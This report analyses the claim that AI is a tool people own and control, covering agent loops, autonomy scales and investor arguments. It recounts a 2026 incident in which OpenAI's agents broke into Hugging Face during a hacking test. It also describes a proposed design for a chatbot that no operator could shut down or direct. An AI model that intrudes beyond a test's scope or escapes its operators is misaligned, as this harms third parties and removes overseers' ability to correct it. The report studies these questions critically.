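# Is AI a tool that people own and control? The investors' claim and the rise of autonomous agents

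## What the 2023 investor essay claimed, and the terms needed to test it

The view that artificial intelligence (AI) is a tool that people own and control, like other machines, is one of the main positions in the debate over how dangerous AI might become. Its best-known statement is in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) posted on 6 June 2023. He wrote that AI amounts to mathematics and code on computers, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". This report calls that description the tool claim. Andreessen concluded that it is a category error to think AI might form a purpose of its own and turn on humanity. The tool claim has become harder to judge since 2023, when most people used AI through a chat window, because companies now also sell AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a person's behalf,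 often with access to that person's files and accounts.

Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, and later co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* recounts. He wrote the essay for political reasons, telling that interviewer that a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington. Shin (2023) reported the remark for Fortune in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’…*. The essay describes a moral panic that various groups were using to demand new laws, and Andreessen wanted AI companies to be free to build as fast as they liked. He also had money at stake, because AI is core to many of the start-ups he invests in, as Guzman (2023) pointed out in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’…* on the day the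 essay appeared. His financial interest is relevant because he discounts many of his critics by asking who pays them, but it doesn't affect whether the tool claim is true.

### Four statements and an inference

The sentence makes four claims: people build AI, own it, use it and control it. Near the top of the essay, Andreessen gives a shorter version with only ownership and control, and adds "like any other technology". The four-part version comes later, where he answers the fear that AI will kill everyone. Both versions seem to imply that people must also control what they own.

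A supermarket chain shows why that does not follow. The shareholders own the company, yet a shareholder who walks into a branch cannot set the price of milk or send a cashier home. The branch manager can do both and may own no shares. Shareholders do control the company indirectly, because they elect the directors, who appoint the executives, who appoint the manager. But exercising that control takes months, and it works only if somebody tells the shareholders what is going on. Each of the four statements therefore needs its own test, because owners have a right to control what they own but may hand over that right, neglect it or lose the means to exercise it.

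The claim that AI is "built by people" would be false only if other AI systems had designed and trained some AI system with nobody directing the work. Heavy use of automation is not enough. An engineer who uses a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) to produce every instruction in a product has still built the product. Developers choose a model's training data and procedure but do not write its behaviour line by line, so the model can surprise them. This is a reason to doubt that people control AI, but not that they build it.

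Whether people own AI depends more on law than on engineering. The claim that they do would be false if a legislature let an AI system own itself, or if copies of a model ran on machines where no person or company had any claim to them. An agent's bad behaviour would not make the claim false, just as a car that rolls downhill with nobody at the wheel still has an owner.

"Used by people" is false under one published definition of a user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as whatever issues the initial request for an agent's services, human or AI. In its example, a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, which then calls on a second agent with specialist knowledge, so the chatbot is the second agent's user. Andreessen can answer that a person still starts the chain. Matt Bornstein, a partner at his firm, argues this in *What Is an AI Agent?*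 (Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues, 2025), a discussion the firm published. He says that wherever the system runs and however well it does, "someone still has to give it a prompt and hit go". On that looser reading, the evidence against the statement would be agents that take up tasks no person asked for, directly or through another machine. The statement could then be true even if the agent chose every step after the prompt.

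Most of the dispute is about whether people control AI. For an AI agent, "people" can mean at least three parties: the developer that trains the model, the deployer that sets it up in a product or workplace, and the user who gives it a task. Any one of them may have control that the others lack. The claim that people control AI fails in a particular case when an agent takes steps that the responsible people forbade, or would have forbidden, and they do not notice or cannot stop it in time. A single case proves little about the technology as a whole, since drivers still control cars even though brakes sometimes fail. Testing the phrase "like any other technology" means comparing AI with other technologies on how often control fails, how much damage results and whether people regain control.

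Andreessen adds an argument about minds to these four statements. He says that evolution primed living things to struggle for survival, and that AI did not come about that way. In his view, AI has no wants or goals because it is not alive, and it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He concludes that fearing AI will decide to kill people is a category error, which means attributing to something a property that things of its kind cannot have, as when someone asks what Tuesday weighs.

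Whether something that is not alive can have goals is a large question, but suppose he is right that it cannot. That would rule out malice, but a machine could still fail to do what its owner intends. A thermostat with a faulty sensor can overheat a house, and a program can delete the wrong database, without wanting anything. The claim that AI is "controlled by people" means that it will do what its owner intends, so that claim needs its own evidence.

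The literary critic Alan Jacobs raised a different objection in marginal notes on the essay. Andreessen promises AI tutors with infinite patience and compassion when he lists benefits, but describes the same systems as mere code that wants nothing when he turns to risks. Jacobs called this a bait and switch, which seems a fair criticism of the rhetoric. Andreessen could drop the word "compassion" and lose little, because a tutor that only behaves patiently would serve a child nearly as well. But the same reasoning supports his critics, who would worry nearly as much about an agent that only behaves as if it had a goal.

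Andreessen complains that people who fear AI offer nothing to test, and asks, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" The same question is worth asking about the claim that AI is a tool people own and control, though in 2023 there was not much to test it on.

### What an AI agent is

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Appenzeller and colleagues at Andreessen's firm had heard it applied to anything from a clever prompt on top of a knowledge base to a system close to human-level general intelligence, and Bornstein thought it was mostly a word for AI applications. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement among researchers back to the 1970s and notes that the term now covers both systems that only call a tool and systems that pursue an objective over many steps.

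People who build AI agents increasingly use a narrower definition that is precise enough to work with. It defines an agent as a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that runs in a loop with software tools, choosing and taking a series of actions toward a task. *Building effective agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in each one. In an agent, the model's own output determines which step comes next.

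For example, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one pass through the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer.

1. The user types an instruction, in Bolin's example a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to its readers. A surrounding program, the harness, combines the instruction with a list of available tools, the name of the current folder and a set of permission rules. The result is the prompt.
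2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model's output is a request for a tool call, here a command that prints the contents of the README.
3. The harness executes the command. The model has only produced text, and it is the harness that acts on the machine.
4. The harness appends the contents of the file to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model's next output may be another command, such as an edit to the file, and the cycle repeats.

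The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting a tool call. By then it may have requested hundreds of tool calls in response to one instruction. Bolin adds that the main output is often the changed files on the machine, and that the closing message is only a notice that the work is finished.

Andreessen's essay describes AI as a program that "runs, takes input, processes, and generates output". Each call to the model in this loop fits that description, but the loop as a whole fits it badly, because each output shapes the next input and nobody writes or reads the inputs in between unless the designers arrange for it. Designers can add checks because every action passes through the harness, which can block a command, record it or hold it until a person approves it. Anthropic recommends stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds, and warns that errors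 can compound over a long run. Its engineers suggest agents for problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take, so a person who starts one has to trust its choices to some degree.

### Autonomy, permission and oversight

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without a person choosing or approving its steps. It differs from capability, which is what the agent could do if left to work. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its makers require it to consult the user before every action, while a weak agent that handles simple jobs unattended can have high autonomy. Companies have begun to write this distinction into their rules. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for governing agents inside a large enterprise, rates an agent's inherent technical abilities on a separate five-level scale.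 Agents at the top level can run independently for extended periods, but whether to let them is a separate decision.

The scale of autonomy most directly relevant to the tool claim has levels that run from "tool" to "agent". It dates from 2023, the same year as Andreessen's essay, and Lassiter and Bent reprint it.

| Level | Role of the AI | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the whole task and passes minor chores to the AI |
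| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it |
| 3 | Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous |

Andreessen's description of AI matches level 1. If he meant that all AI is at level 1, any system that works at level 3 or 4 is a counterexample. But he could also have meant that people keep the final say at every level. The scale alone cannot refute that claim, because it records only who does the work, not who can stop it.

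The label on level 5 is slightly misleading. Lassiter and Bent note that it departs from the older use of "agent" and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, so a product's name is a poor guide to its level. They also write that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation, but they rely on a 2025 work, which is old for a claim about what exists in late 2026.

Feng and colleagues base their own scale on the user's role, which goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. They hold the model, the tools and the request constant to show that the same agent can operate at any level. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver is contacted only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot get past. An observer can read a log of the agent's activity but, in Lassiter and Bent's summary, cannot give input or change its course. Observers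 lack control because somebody designed the product that way, whereas an agent that escapes takes away control that people meant to keep. Both cases count against the claim that the user controls the agent, but only the escape shows that the designers lacked control as well.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the more autonomous a system is, the more "we cede human control". This is true of control over the steps, but less obviously true of control over the result. Someone who leaves a washing machine running has given up every intermediate decision but can still switch it off. Two further terms are needed to tell when an agent is like the washing machine in this respect.

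A delegated permission is access or authority that a person gives an agent in advance, such as access to files and accounts or authority to make payments and run commands. It varies independently of autonomy. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with one agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background, and another that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. In Codex, the prompt includes a message on which folders the agent may write to, whether it may reach the network and when it must ask before it runs a command. The message describes a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent's commands run. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, and a user who has carefully restricted the folders could easily believe that the restriction covers those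 tools too.

The other is human oversight, a person's ability to see what an agent does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, grades systems by how a person is involved in their actions, and Lassiter and Bent reproduce the grades. In the first grade, the system only recommends and a person acts. With a "human in the loop", the system proposes an action and waits for approval, a design also known as per-action approval. With a "human on the loop", it proceeds unless a person steps in, and with a "human out of the loop", it proceeds alone. If the supervisor is away, an agent that waits for approval stops, while one that proceeds unless someone objects carries on. Even per-action approval doesn't guarantee that a person has judged the action, because they may approve a command without understanding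 it.

### From chat assistants to the events of 2026

In 2023 the typical product was a chat assistant, which left any action to the person who read its answers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) contrasts one such assistant, the stand-alone ChatGPT 3.5, with later systems that use tools. In 2024 Anthropic let its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, and the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an agent for programming. In 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on its user's behalf. The same year, in *Designing agentic loops*, the software developer Simon Willison called coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI "a genuine step change", because they could run the code they had written and correct its errors. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of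 their hacking abilities.

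## The investors' case that AI remains property under human control

The investors who call AI a tool kept doing so after companies began to sell agents, but they changed what they meant by control. In 2023 Andreessen argued that people control AI because it is a program on machines that people run. By October 2026, three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, he was writing about agents that nobody in a company kept track of and how to bring them under control. By then David Sacks, another investor, who had advised President Trump on AI, had begun telling developers that controlling AI was their job.

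### Andreessen under questioning

Andreessen defended his essay at length in the 2023 Stratechery interview with Ben Thompson, who mostly agreed with him but pressed him on the weak points. Thompson asked why people should not expect to end up like chimpanzees, kept in zoos by a cleverer species. Andreessen repeated his essay's argument about evolution and added that engineers build software deliberately, as a tool. He said that "it has what we design into it", and that nobody designed in a drive to conquer. That last step is doubtful, because engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, and the model may well contain things that nobody put there on purpose.

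His argument about hardware was stronger. Andreessen joked that a hostile "baby AGI" in a Californian laboratory wants to take over the world but can't, because the chip maker Nvidia has sold out. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as a person at most mental work.) A large model needs a building, chips and electricity that somebody pays for, so, as Thompson concluded, people could switch it off. That holds whether or not machines have minds. But the owner has to notice the trouble and accept the disruption of switching the model off, which could be serious for a company that has handed its payroll to an agent. Software can also run on machines whose owners never agreed to have it. Computer worms spread this way, though they have no intelligence.

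Thompson also asked about accidents such as the paperclip problem, in which a powerful machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. Andreessen thought the story contradicts itself because the machine has to be clever enough to get past every safeguard, make its own chips and manipulate people, yet too stupid to question whether paperclips are worth the trouble. He was attacking the assumption, called orthogonality, that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. Thompson noticed that Andreessen seemed to need the same assumption, since he expected a machine with enormous intelligence and no will.

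Andreessen never quite answered that. He compared orthogonality to the Marxist idea of false consciousness, then said that anyone could already have a moral argument with a chatbot and that chatbots were very good at it. They were, but skill in moral argument is poor evidence of conduct, since many people who could explain why fraud is wrong have committed it.

Andreessen's complaint about evidence is stronger. He had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and found extrapolations across billions of years but no testable hypothesis. When Thompson asked for a test of Andreessen's own position, Andreessen pointed to existing systems: "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" Thompson later asked what could change his mind. Andreessen said he would worry if an AI woke up one day and did devious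 things that it had decided to do, such as building its own chip plants or fusion generator, or paying a hitman to kill him and leaving a money trail.

He can fairly say that no AI system has done any of these things, but a great deal could go wrong without reaching the bar he set. If an agent breaks into another company's servers during a test, most people would say that somebody had lost control of it, even though it has not hired a killer.

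The argument from history is that people have often predicted ruin from new technology and been wrong. Engineers build a thing, test it, discover its risks and work out how to contain them, and Andreessen credits this method with most of the progress since the discovery of fire. Thompson offered nuclear power as an example of misplaced fear, since its safety record is very good even counting the worst accidents. To explain why he discounted the AI pioneers who had become afraid of AI, Andreessen added that many of nuclear power's fiercest opponents were nuclear physicists, who understood the physics but had terrible judgement about its effect on society. Thompson asked whether people might say the same of a man who made his name with a web browser, and Andreessen agreed that they might. However, learning by trial and error requires that the errors be small enough to survive. Nuclear power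 is also an awkward example for an opponent of regulation, because governments have licensed and inspected reactors for most of the industry's life.

The investors also rely on markets, and Sacks makes this argument most directly. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) quotes his 13 September 2026 post on X, which argued that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably or without authorisation. For example, a company might cancel its contract for a refund agent that starts giving money away, so the developer has a reason to fix the agent even without a regulator. This pressure is strongest when the customer suffers the harm and can identify its source. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test, so it had no contract to cancel.

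### From prompting a model to managing a staff

Sacks, who co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, defended human control in August 2025 on different grounds from Andreessen's. He argued that the models of the day still needed people. In a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced, he wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". An objective function is the quantity that a system tries to maximise, and he seems to have meant that people still chose the models' goals. He also argued that models needed context and heavy prompting, that someone had to verify their output, and that a business had to repeat this cycle many times to get anything of value.

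In a shorter post of 3 August, which the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reproduced, Sacks wrote that AI works "middle-to-middle", a phrase he borrowed from the investor Balaji Srinivasan. Sacks said that humans do the work at the ends, which he described as supervision. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, took the longer post to mean that humans were still in control.

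Sacks's second reason for calm was that five large American companies were competing, with models that performed about equally well, and none was pulling ahead. He expected a balance of power among people equipped with AI, with no single system ruling everyone. He was more afraid of an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) added that technology leaders have often lost to latecomers, as the early search engines lost to Google. Such competition may well prevent a monopoly, but it has much less bearing on whether an agent will do what its user asks, since all five companies could sell agents that sometimes don't.

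The argument from prompting was always likely to become outdated, and Sacks himself warned that the race was moving fast and the situation could change. His argument also mixes a fact about the models with a requirement for businesses. In 2025, models relied on people to choose their tasks, while businesses had to check the output if they wanted good results. An agent will usually carry on whether or not anybody checks its work.

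Andreessen's firm was meanwhile looking forward to products that needed much less prompting. In *Big Ideas 2026*, the outlook that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published in December 2025, Zhang, Wang and Andrusko (2025) described a move from prompting to execution, in which AI "stops being something you ask, and becomes something that does". They also expected designers to start laying out software for agents to read, instead of putting human readers first. Andreessen has backed agents under his own name too, in the post "Investing in Cognition", about the start-up behind the programming agent Devin. The firm lists the post on its page for *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), an interview from April. In the interview, he played down the pace of change, arguing that the world is messy and contains eight billion people, so things will move more slowly than utopians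 and doomers expect.

A month later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AGI had already arrived. TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* quotes him as saying that the newest models were "as smart as a person" and that 99% of the time they gave him better answers than nearly any expert he could reach. ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* points out that he cited no scientific definition of AGI or industry consensus, so this was his own impression. The claim is compatible with what he said in 2023, because he had always expected AI to be very intelligent but have no will of its own. He could even count it in his favour, since by his reckoning AGI had arrived and nobody had seized power.

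Andreessen's account of how people work with these systems is harder to reconcile with the word "tool". According to ForkLog, he said that programmers at the cutting edge in Silicon Valley run about 20 bots at once, day and night, and check the results every ten minutes, which leaves half a minute for each bot. He expected that within a year people would routinely have 10 to 20 assistants, each with 10 to 20 helpers of its own. After that, he expected structures in which "bots manage bots that manage other bots", with up to 1,000 agents under one developer. He called what the programmer would oversee "an org chart of bots", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

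A person in that position is a manager. Someone using a hammer decides on every blow and sees where it lands, but a manager sets goals, looks at results and depends on reports for what happened in between. Managers do control their staff, and courts and shareholders take that control seriously. But economists have written for decades about how it fails, usually as the principal–agent problem. The person who gives the instructions (the principal) cannot watch everything, and the person who carries them out (the agent) may have other interests or do the job badly.

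Andreessen would probably answer that bots make better staff because they have no interests of their own. He told Rogan that a bot will cheerfully redo a design a dozen times, never gets drunk or sick, and "never files HR complaints". If he is right, managing a thousand bots is a quality-control problem, but still a large one, because the person at the top relies mainly on the bots in the middle to find out what the lowest bots did.

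One detail in the interview supports him. He said programmers had stopped sleeping because if they went to bed, they would not be there to keep their 20 coding agents working. Agents that needed someone awake to keep them busy were not yet working very independently. But he also said the same programmers were leaving bots to work around the clock, which seems to conflict with the first claim, and both claims come from an enthusiast on a talk show.

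### Bringing agents to order

In June 2026 Andreessen still argued, in a conversation with the writer Michael Malice, that common fears of technology rest on a misunderstanding. The firm's summary of the conversation, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), reports his prediction that AI will expand what people can do rather than replace them. Four months later, he conceded more than he had before.

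Andreessen (2026), in *Let Chaos Reign, and Then Rein In Chaos*, quotes Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit. Masad wrote that most agents run from chat windows, personal accounts and one-off scripts, with whatever passwords and data someone gave them. He added, "Nobody decided what they could touch, and nobody can see what they did." Andreessen praises him for calling this chaos and argues that important technologies usually arrive chaotically.

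Andreessen supports this view by comparing agents to earlier office technologies. In the early 1980s, office workers wanted personal computers so badly that they told their purchasing departments they were ordering an oscilloscope, a typewriter or even a desk. A 1983 newspaper article warned of "shadow" data-processing departments out of management's sight. Spreadsheets came next, full of formula errors, and often only the person who had made one understood it. Andreessen thinks these "rogue spreadsheets" posed a very similar challenge to the "rogue agents" of 2026. When email arrived, some managers thought it reasonable to require approval before staff sent a message. Companies kept all three technologies but limited them through measures such as access rules, locked cells, version histories and audits. Andreessen and Masad call such a set of limits a habitat, and they want one for agents.

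This is a better argument for "like any other technology" than anything in the 2023 essay, because it compares particular failures with particular remedies. The comparison is weakest where agents differ most from office software. A faulty spreadsheet does nothing until a person acts on it, so a colleague may catch the mistake first, whereas an agent may act on its own error within seconds, using somebody's real password. The remedies Andreessen lists also took time to work out, and companies lived with the mistakes in the meantime.

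The essay also changes the tool claim. If nobody can see what most agents did, then people were not overseeing most agents in October 2026. The word "most" deserves some suspicion, since Replit launched its product for businesses that same day and stood to gain sales if agents seemed poorly controlled. But Andreessen, who made the tool claim, quoted the description with approval, and on his account companies still have to build control over agents.

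### "If you can't control it, then don't do it"

Sacks moved in the same direction during his quarrel with Anthropic, though he started closer to that position. Andreessen had called the worry about a superintelligence that "grows beyond our control" a category error, but Sacks said on a podcast in May 2025 that it was legitimate. He objected only that people were hyping it far past the evidence. His remark is reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring and partisan collection.

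In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He listed losing control of AI systems among the risks and called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sacks responded in a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. "Why are you acting like this is something that you can't control?" he asked of Amodei, and added, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He said companies that could not make their products safe should step aside for people who could.

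Sacks's question implies that developers do control AI and are pretending otherwise, but the instruction that follows it makes sense only if a developer might really lack control. He combined the claim that people control AI with the claim that owners ought to control it. An agent's escape from its owner would count against the first claim but not the second, because an owner who fails in a duty still has that duty. No incident could refute the second claim, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a prediction that incidents won't happen.

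In some ways the duty to control AI is the more useful idea, because it settles who has to act and stops a company from blaming its own software. But such a duty is only needed if AI can get out of control, so accepting it means giving up the reassurance that Andreessen offered in 2023.

Sacks departs further from Andreessen in a clip that circulated in December 2026 and that Freedom Bunker also quotes. He said his biggest worry was that a developer might train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, "free to reject the instructions of humans, including its creator". He called this a recipe for Frankenstein and suspected Anthropic of following it with its Claude models. The charge is his own, and he is hostile to Anthropic, but it assumes that a company's training could produce a model that refuses to obey. If so, obedience depends on how developers train AI and does not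 follow from its being made of code.

If no company could control its most advanced systems, Sacks's rule of "don't do it" would amount to a general halt, which he told CBS News he doesn't want because China would race ahead. He avoids this conflict because he believes developers can manage the risks. His rule therefore depends on a factual claim about control, and he gave CBS News little evidence for it.

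*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants to discipline AI through product liability, which would make developers pay for the harm their products do, and that he opposes any system of official approval. In August he had mocked one such proposal as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China won. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Under product liability, courts award damages only after someone has been hurt, which is late if the harm is large.

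Each side accuses the other of arguing from financial interest, with some justification. Sacks's firm invests in technology companies. Common Dreams reports that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders have put $115 million into the 2026 midterm elections. It cites a New York Times report that $50 million of the firm's money went to a network supporting candidates friendly to AI. When Thompson said in 2023 that venture capitalists tend to promote whatever they have invested in, Andreessen asked sarcastically whether Thompson's other guests never did the same, and added that he tried not to mention particular companies. Three years later, Andreessen wrote an essay praising Replit on the day of its product launch.

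The AI companies have an equally large interest in the debate, though neither side's interest settles whether agents stay under control. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a strategy of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to protect the firms they are supposed to restrain, for example by making compliance too expensive for start-ups. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also asks what the two companies stand to gain from warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. Such warnings also advertise how powerful the products are. On the other hand, Amodei was asking his own industry to slow down, which would presumably reduce Anthropic's sales, and he acknowledges in the essay that people accuse the company of hype and capture.

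### Bots that nobody is supposed to control

Andreessen's circle has also supported projects whose appeal was that no person would be in charge. The most famous was Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey that had its own account on X. On 9 July 2024 Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address that the bot had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. He had first discussed terms with the bot in public and said they were acceptable. That October the bot promoted a new cryptocurrency called GOAT, whose market value soon reached $300 million. In *Truth Terminal*, an episode of their podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) described the bot as "an autonomous chatbot" that produced its posts independently.

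Truth Terminal was less independent than it appeared. IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding* (2024) reported at the time of the grant that Ayrey filtered the bot's posts before they appeared, though he said the posts were its own. Protos adds that he described the bot as semi-autonomous and that it often relied on human discretion. An anonymous developer created GOAT, although many traders believed the bot had. Because Ayrey could hold back any post, his control was close to per-action approval, and Truth Terminal is not a counterexample to the claim that AI is a tool. Still, about a year after comparing AI to a toaster, Andreessen was happy to pay for the appearance of a machine with plans of its own.

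His firm's cryptocurrency team soon proposed AI agents that no person controls. Haig dates the team's forecast to 4 December in *A16z Predict AI Agents, DUNAs, and Tokenization Will Drive Crypto Innovation*. In the forecast, *A few of the things we’re excited about in crypto (2025)*, by Boneh, Broner and colleagues, the investor Carra Wu regrets that AI systems still cannot take part in markets in a "verifiably autonomous (read: not human-controlled) way". She looks forward to agents that hold their own wallets and perhaps to an AI that owns and operates a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers.

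Four of her colleagues sketched how a chatbot could become independent of its operators. It would run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner. It would earn money from its social media followers and keep it in cryptocurrency. The secret keys needed to spend the money would stay inside the sealed area, so that "no one has access to those secret keys other than that software". Copies of the software would run on a network that anyone may join, with a protocol to keep them in agreement, so the chatbot would keep running if one computer were switched off. The team thought such a chatbot might become "the first truly autonomous billion-dollar entity", and acknowledged that regulation might be necessary as risks develop.

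The proposal contradicts almost every part of the claim that AI is a tool people own and control. Nobody could direct the bot or spend its money. A person would own each computer, but no single owner could shut the bot down, a safeguard Thompson and Andreessen had relied on in 2023. A court might still rule that the money belongs to somebody, but it would struggle to collect it. The forecast does not bind Andreessen, since the firm's disclaimer attributes such views to the individuals who express them, and the team was only predicting a product. Still, the team's excitement about a design for putting AI beyond human control suggests that they do not think this is impossible.

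The investors reply that delegating a job to something is a way of using it. Masad (2026), in *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company*, describes businesses where people set the direction and agents carry out the work. On this view, the owner of such a business uses its agents much as a landlord uses a letting agency, even if she approves none of their individual decisions. Even the chatbot with the sealed keys would start with people choosing to launch it.

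The reply works as a defence of "used by people". It also supports much of "controlled by people", because the landlord can read the agency's accounts, give it new instructions or dismiss it. An agent in one of Masad's companies could be controlled in the same way, provided somebody can see what it did. The people who launched the chatbot would no longer control it, because its designers meant them to have none of those powers.

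## The case that agents are products and their makers must answer for them

Some of the AI industry's harshest critics describe AI almost exactly as Andreessen does. In September 2026 a columnist for Salon wrote that models are "lines of code written by people" and run on infrastructure "that those people own". Andreessen had used much the same premises to argue that companies should be free to build as fast as they liked, but the columnist concluded that the creators should take the blame for any harm, since they were quick to take the credit when a model did well.

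On this view an agent is a product, and the companies that make and run it must answer for what it does. Sacks partly agrees, because he wants courts to make developers pay for harm. Supporters in universities, campaign groups and state governments also want investigators to examine how the companies make decisions, and California has asked a judge to change how OpenAI runs its tests.

### The argument about "AI model hazards"

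After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to speak of misalignment, which means that a system pursues something its developers did not intend. In August it wrote that agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

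*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 3 November 2026) argues that calling agents "misaligned" or "rogue" is wrong and helps the company. According to the paper, a model has no intent or knowledge of its own, and its outputs result from human processes and decisions. An agent may take a long series of actions that nobody approves one by one, but OpenAI's decision-makers set its goals and limits. The paper therefore holds that investigators should not start by asking why the model behaved as it did, because that helps the company defend itself by saying the behaviour was new and nobody expected it.

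The authors prefer the term "AI model hazards", the subject of a report they released through Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They use it to mean conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, for which investigators can hold a company accountable without a theory of the model's intentions. After a warehouse fire, for example, an investigator asks who stored solvent next to a heater and who silenced the alarm.

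In the Hugging Face case, the human decisions are easy to find. Branch points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026) that OpenAI chose to develop a system with these abilities, chose the test's conditions and objectives, and chose to leave safeguards off. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, thought the early coverage was overblown, and said in Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026) that the system "was doing the type of thing it was being tested to do" and had merely found a different channel. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI's staff had several warnings. The company resumed the test days before the break-in, even though an alert had just revealed an intrusion with administrator-level access to one of its internal tools.

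This is good evidence that people at OpenAI could have stopped that test. But Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled", which is harder to support. OpenAI made partial fixes before resuming, and the agents reached Hugging Face anyway. Better fixes might have stopped them. The public record isn't enough to tell, because it comes mostly from OpenAI, Hugging Face and a joint report by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk. METR acknowledged that the report did not cover how effective the safeguards were.

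The comparison with a fire also fails in one respect, because a fire doesn't look for a way out. A tiger escaping from a zoo is a closer match. It is fair to blame the zoo, because it chose the animal, the cage and the lock. But investigators would still need to study how the tiger opened the lock to make the next cage safer. In the same way, the model's behaviour is worth investigating for safety, even if it matters less for assigning blame.

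As with the AI companies' other warnings, some critics, including the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, suspect that the dramatic language is advertising (Hindustan Times, *‘Primarily a PR story’*). In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) warns that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. They may be right about the motive, but "misaligned" is an awkward word for a defendant to use. A carmaker that announced that its brakes sometimes failed to work as designed would be describing a defect, and its customers' lawyers could use the announcement against it.

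### Safety outside the model

The idea that investigators should look past the model predates the break-in. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in March 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, and Mihir Kshirsagar, one of Nguyen's co-authors, gave them feedback on a draft. The essay's first example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks people into clicking a link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. Developers could stop the model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, so the useful defences are elsewhere, such as in the software that scans incoming mail.

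Narayanan and Kapoor argued that if safety were a property of models, a company could certify a model as safe and owe damages only when that guarantee failed. Because safety depends on the setting, they found the question of responsibility "extremely messy". They thought that developers had a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, but that the law had no way to make them do so.

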